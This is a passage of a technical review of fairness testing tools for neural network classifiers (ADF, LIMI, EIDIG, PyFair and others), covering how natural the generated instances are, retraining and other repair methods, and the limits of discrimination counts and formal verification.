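A discriminatory instance matters less if no such person could exist. *Latent Imitator* gives the example of a loan to a 10-year-old and argues that tools such as ADF can misjudge a model's fairness by counting such cases. It proposes LIMI, a black-box tool that uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce records that resemble real ones. The network's generator turns a list of random numbers into a record. LIMI approximates the boundary between lists whose records the classifier labels differently, moves random lists onto it, and checks the resulting records for discrimination.

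The LIMI team measured naturalness by comparing the generated instances with the original data. The score averages how closely the distribution of each attribute and the relationships between pairs of attributes match the original. LIMI scored between 80% and 83% on every dataset, while ADF averaged 69.1%, AEQUITAS 58.3% and SG 48.6%. ADF probably does better than AEQUITAS and SG because it starts from real records and changes them in small steps.

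The measure favours LIMI to some extent, since LIMI's generator is trained to reproduce the distribution that scores well. It also describes a set of records as a whole and does not show whether any particular record is possible. Still, the gap is consistent across datasets.

LIMI's advantage in the number of instances found is less certain. In the LIMI paper's evaluation, with race protected in the census data, LIMI found 132,018 instances in an hour and ADF found 11,827. When Quan and colleagues ran both tools without that time limit, LIMI found 17,848 and ADF found 45,150.

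Quan and colleagues answer the criticism about realism with measurements. Starting from 1,000 census records, they generated instances with every tool and measured how far these differed from the originals. The average cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of values point in the same direction, was between 0.038 and 0.058 for all the tools. On a second measure, which compares whole distributions, the values were between 0.007 and 0.014. They conclude that all the methods preserve the original distribution because they make small changes within each attribute's allowed range.

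A short cosine distance to real records is weak evidence that the generated records are realistic. The distance depends on how the categories happen to be numbered, and a record can be close to a real one and still be impossible. The census data include each person's relationship to others in the household, so when the discrimination check changes only a husband's gender, it creates a record of a female husband that differs from a real one only in gender.

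### Where the method stands now

Researchers still build on these tools. In a doctoral project described in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, Roya Nasiri plans to adapt gradient-guided sampling to networks that process connected records, such as people linked by friendships or bank clients with similar accounts. ADF treats each record as independent, but in a graph, a change to one person can alter the predictions for their neighbours. Nasiri also repeats the criticism that white-box tools often fail to generate natural instances, and intends to preserve graph features such as the number of links each person has.

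Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, object that existing generators ignore how other attributes interact with the protected one. In the census data, for example, younger people are more likely to be single, so age and marital status can jointly influence a prediction. Their framework, CausalFT, estimates a causal graph from the training data and picks the unprotected attribute most strongly affected by the protected one. It keeps both attributes fixed while an existing generator changes the others. Du and Chen added CausalFT to six generators and report that it revealed more discrimination in 93% of 1,296 test cases.

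However, CausalFT also relaxes the definition of a discriminatory instance by allowing the two records in a pair to differ in the related attribute as well as the protected one. If a model gives different labels to an unmarried 25-year-old and a married 50-year-old, marital status may be the reason, and the pair would not count as age discrimination under ADF's definition.

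## Retraining a classifier on the instances found

Zhang and colleagues want many discriminatory instances mainly as training data. Udeshi and colleagues set the precedent by building automatic retraining into AEQUITAS. Zhang and colleagues add a random 5% of the instances ADF generates to the original training data and retrain the network. They do this five times and report the average.

For tabular data, they also measure the effect of retraining as AEQUITAS does, by drawing a large random sample of inputs and comparing the share that are discriminatory instances before and after.

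### What label the added instances receive

A generated record describes no real person, so it has no true label, and the network gives two different labels to the pair. Retraining requires choosing one. Zhang and colleagues do not state their choice in the journal preprint. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) write in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* that ADF and its successor EIDIG both relabel the sampled instances by majority voting. Usually this means several separately trained classifiers each predict a label, and the most common prediction becomes the new label.

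The label given to each added record can decide whether retraining helps. Suppose the network predicts a high income for a man and a low income for an otherwise identical woman, and the search has saved the man's record. Adding it with the label "high" would change little, because the network already predicts that, while the label "low" would push the man's prediction towards the woman's. The two predictions may then agree, but both would be wrong if most people with that record earn a high income.

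A vote draws on other classifiers, but they probably learned from the same data and may share the bias. If most of them also predict a high income for the man, the vote returns the label that does little good in retraining.

### Results on tabular data

The table gives the discrimination rate of each network before retraining and after retraining on each tool's instances.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Before | ADF | SG | AEQUITAS |
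|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Age | 10.88% | 2.26% | 2.41% | 4.03% |
| Census | Race | 9.75% | 6.15% | 6.89% | 7.05% |
| Census | Gender | 3.14% | 1.65% | 1.90% | 2.33% |
| Bank | Age | 4.60% | 1.19% | 2.04% | 1.68% |
| Credit | Age | 27.93% | 12.05% | 13.19% | 13.91% |
| Credit | Gender | 7.68% | 3.93% | 4.66% | 4.58% |

Retraining on ADF's instances lowered the rate by 57.2% on average, compared with 45.1% for AEQUITAS's and 49.1% for SG's. The reduction ranged from 79% for age in the census data to 37% for race. When age was the protected attribute in the credit data, the retrained network still had a higher rate than any census or bank network had before retraining.

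ADF's instances produced the larger reduction in all six cases, but there were also far more of them. If the 5% refers to the totals in the main experiment, the census network for age was retrained with about 12,850 instances when they came from ADF and about 300 when they came from AEQUITAS, a 43-fold difference. The reduction was 79% with ADF's instances and 63% with AEQUITAS's. Adding equal numbers from each tool would have shown whether ADF's instances are also better individually.

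The credit network would have received about 11,700 synthetic records on top of 600 real ones. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy after retraining for any dataset, so it is unknown whether the network could still assess credit. This is a serious omission, because a network that gives everyone the same label has a discrimination rate of zero.

Quan and colleagues tried multitask learning, which penalizes a network when a second classifier attached to it can identify the protected attribute. On the credit data and COMPAS, the resulting networks gave every input the same label, so no search found a discriminatory instance in them.

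### Results on text

Random sampling almost never produces a meaningful comment, so for the text experiments Zhang and colleagues instead ran ADF on the test data to generate new discriminatory instances, about 156,000 for each network and protected attribute. They then measured what share of these were no longer discriminatory after retraining. The average was 60.2%, and the results ranged from 40.4% to 72.4%.

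This figure is not comparable with the 57.2% for tables. The original network's score is fixed in advance, because the test set contains only inputs on which that network discriminates. Almost any change to the network will move its decision boundary and stop it discriminating on some of these inputs, but the test does not count new discriminatory instances elsewhere. Retraining on the original data alone would have been a useful control. The test may also favour ADF, since the same search produced both the added instances and the test set.

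The team also compared retraining with certified training, which calculates an upper limit on the harm that any allowed change to an input could do and trains the network to keep that limit low. Certified training averaged 61.0% on the same measure, close to the average for retraining, but the results differed between the two kinds of recurrent network in the experiment. Retraining did better in six of eight cases on long short-term memory networks, and certified training did better in seven of eight on gated recurrent unit networks. Certified training covers all the protected words in one run, but it does not measure how biased the original network was.

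The team varied the method of generating instances in two text cases. The HotFlip version of ADF, which finds more instances in the global phase, improved the score by 3 to 5 percentage points over the ASC version. Attacking single comments instead of pairs changed the score by less than 1.5 points, and in one case the single-comment attack was slightly better.

### Later tests of retraining

Other teams have reported larger reductions. Zheng and colleagues retrained their networks on 10% of the instances from each tool, also five times. The discrimination rate fell by 83.3% with ADF's instances, 81.2% with AEQUITAS's and 87.2% with those from their own tool, NeuronFair. These averages pool the rates from all the datasets. On the six combinations in the original experiment, averaged as they were there, ADF's reduction was about 80%, compared with the original 57.2%. The two experiments differ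 most on race in the census data, where Zheng and colleagues found that the rate fell from 8.91% to 0.75%.

The rerun also weakens the case for generating as many instances as possible. ADF had found many more instances than AEQUITAS in these networks, but the reductions were almost equal. AEQUITAS's instances gave slightly larger reductions for race in the census data and for age in the bank data.

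Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, who built EIDIG, reported in their abstract an 80.03% reduction "with a limited accuracy loss". Zheng and colleagues measured a loss directly, though only on images. When they retrained face detectors on ADF's instances, the share of faces detected fell by an average of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for NeuronFair's.

### Repairs that need no generated instances

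Quan and colleagues compared retraining with simpler repairs. They retrained on EIDIG's instances because EIDIG had outperformed ADF at this task. They also tried flipping-based augmentation, which adds a copy of each training record with the protected value changed and the label kept.

Flipping the gender entry solves the labelling problem because both records in each pair carry the real record's label. The entry then no longer helps the network predict the label, so training does little to make the network use it. Flipping also requires no search.

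The table shows how many discriminatory instances ADF found in each network, averaged over the protected attributes of each dataset. LSAC contains records of American law students. The last two columns are for repairs described below.

| Dataset | Original | EIDIG's instances added | Flipped copies added | Loss-based repair | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 176,531 | 23,296 | 534 | 7 | 40,060 |
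| Bank | 236,844 | 99,100 | 829 | 12 | 131,750 |
| Credit | 155,459 | 21,111 | 3,237 | 1,898 | 162,098 |
| COMPAS | 192 | 499 | 9 | 4 | 108 |
| LSAC | 164,114 | 86,798 | 287 | 8 | 80,350 |
| Average accuracy | 80.4% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |

The original and repaired networks have to be compared row by row because Quan and colleagues calculate the two overall averages differently. They give equal weight to 16 combinations of dataset and protected attributes for the original networks, but to the five datasets for the repaired ones.

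Retraining on generated instances reduced the count by 87% on the census data but by only 47% on LSAC, and the count more than doubled on COMPAS. Flipping reduced it by at least 95% on every dataset. Flipping also lowered accuracy on the credit data from 76.2% to 71.2%, but by no more than one percentage point on any other dataset. A simple change to the training data therefore appears to work better for repair than the computationally intensive search.

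Quan and colleagues' own repair changes the loss instead of the data:

L = L_cls + λ · Σₓ Σₖ ‖f(x) − f(xₖ)‖₁

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss, x runs over the training records, and the xₖ are the versions of x with other values of the protected attributes. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the model's output probabilities for x and xₖ, and λ, the weight of the penalty, is set to 1. If the network gives a man a 70% chance of a high income and an otherwise identical woman 60%, their probabilities of high and low income each differ by 0.1, so the penalty is 0.2. Both would be labelled "high", but the penalty still pulls their outputs together before they can end up on opposite sides of the decision boundary. This repair left the fewest instances on every dataset and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6 points.

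CARE, a 2022 method by Jun Sun and colleagues, repairs the network without retraining it on generated instances. It uses causal analysis to find the neurons responsible for the unwanted behaviour, then adjusts their weights with particle swarm optimization, in which candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. In the census data, CARE reduced the count by 77%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.3%. The count rose slightly in the credit data.

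Deleting the protected column would bring every count in the table to zero, even if the network could still infer the attribute from other data. The counts therefore cannot show whether a repair stops that inference.

### Why a low count is not proof

A search may find fewer instances because the network is fairer or because the search works less well on it. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer networks have smoother gradients, which give ADF less guidance. In the census networks trained with flipped copies, ADF found 534 instances and their genetic search, GRFT, found 7,284. Flipping had reduced discrimination by a factor of about 330 by ADF's count, but only about 65 by GRFT's.

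Random sampling does not need gradients, but it can miss rare cases. If a tester draws 10,000 inputs and finds no discriminatory instance, the true rate could be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. In a domain of ten trillion inputs, that would be three billion instances. Huang and colleagues tested four bank networks that had a sampled rate of 0% and found a discriminatory instance in each.

Formal verification tries to settle the matter for all inputs at once. Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network that share the unprotected attributes n but have separate protected values, p and p′. The first layer of each copy computes

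z = W_P·p + W_N·n + b  and  z′ = W_P·p′ + W_N·n + b

where W_P and W_N are the original weights on the protected and unprotected attributes and b is a list of constants. The later layers run separately, and a final node outputs 1 if the two labels differ. Any input for which the joined network outputs 1 is therefore a discriminatory pair.

PyFair looks for such an input using concolic testing, which is related to the symbolic execution that inspired SG. It takes its branches from the network itself rather than from an approximate decision tree, as SG did. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero, so it acts as a branch. If PyFair explores every possible path and the labels always match, no discriminatory instance exists.

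The proof holds only if the solver represents the network and its input domain exactly, and it does not automatically cover rounding errors in the running software. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

Huang and colleagues applied PyFair to a network trained on census data, with race, age and sex as protected attributes. Retraining on the instances ADF found had reduced the network's sampled discrimination rate from 9.33% to 2.61%, but PyFair still found a discriminatory pair after nearly seven hours. It also found one in each of two networks retrained with EIDIG, which had sampled rates of 1.00% and 1.24%. These pairs show that none of the three networks is free of individual discrimination. They do not contradict the improvement from retraining, because a single pair is little evidence of how often a network discriminates.

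Proving that a network is fair is harder still. Huang and colleagues made five fair credit networks by setting every weight from the protected input to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the column. PyFair verified two of them within its limit of 1,800 seconds, one only two seconds before the limit. Proof is difficult because a network can have so many paths. Zheng and colleagues' credit network has 124 hidden neurons, so it could have up to 2¹²⁴ combinations of branches, or about 2 × 10³⁷, before PyFair doubles the network. Many of these combinations are impossible, but the solver still has to rule them out.

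### Repair, referral or abandonment

Another option is to leave the network unchanged but stop it from deciding cases where it is likely to discriminate. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Invariants*, trained decision trees to recognize these cases and turned the trees into rules. When a new input matches a rule, their tool, Remi, withholds the automatic decision and can refer the case to a person. They report that this reduced discriminatory decisions in neural networks by 40% to 70%, more than the retraining methods they compared it with. Part of that reduction comes from making fewer automatic decisions, and the benefit of a referral depends on how fairly the person decides.

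Zhang and colleagues want to improve biased models rather than abandon them, because the technology is useful and human decisions are not completely fair either. They acknowledge that discrimination is one reason why parts of the United States have restricted face recognition in public places, and that complete fairness is hard to achieve in deep learning. They think the underlying problem is that training can absorb or even magnify discrimination in historical data. They argue that a model should be at least as fair as human decision-making.

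None of their experiments tests a network against that standard. That would require giving loan officers, for example, pairs of applications that differ only in a protected attribute, and checking whether their decisions change more or less often than the network's.
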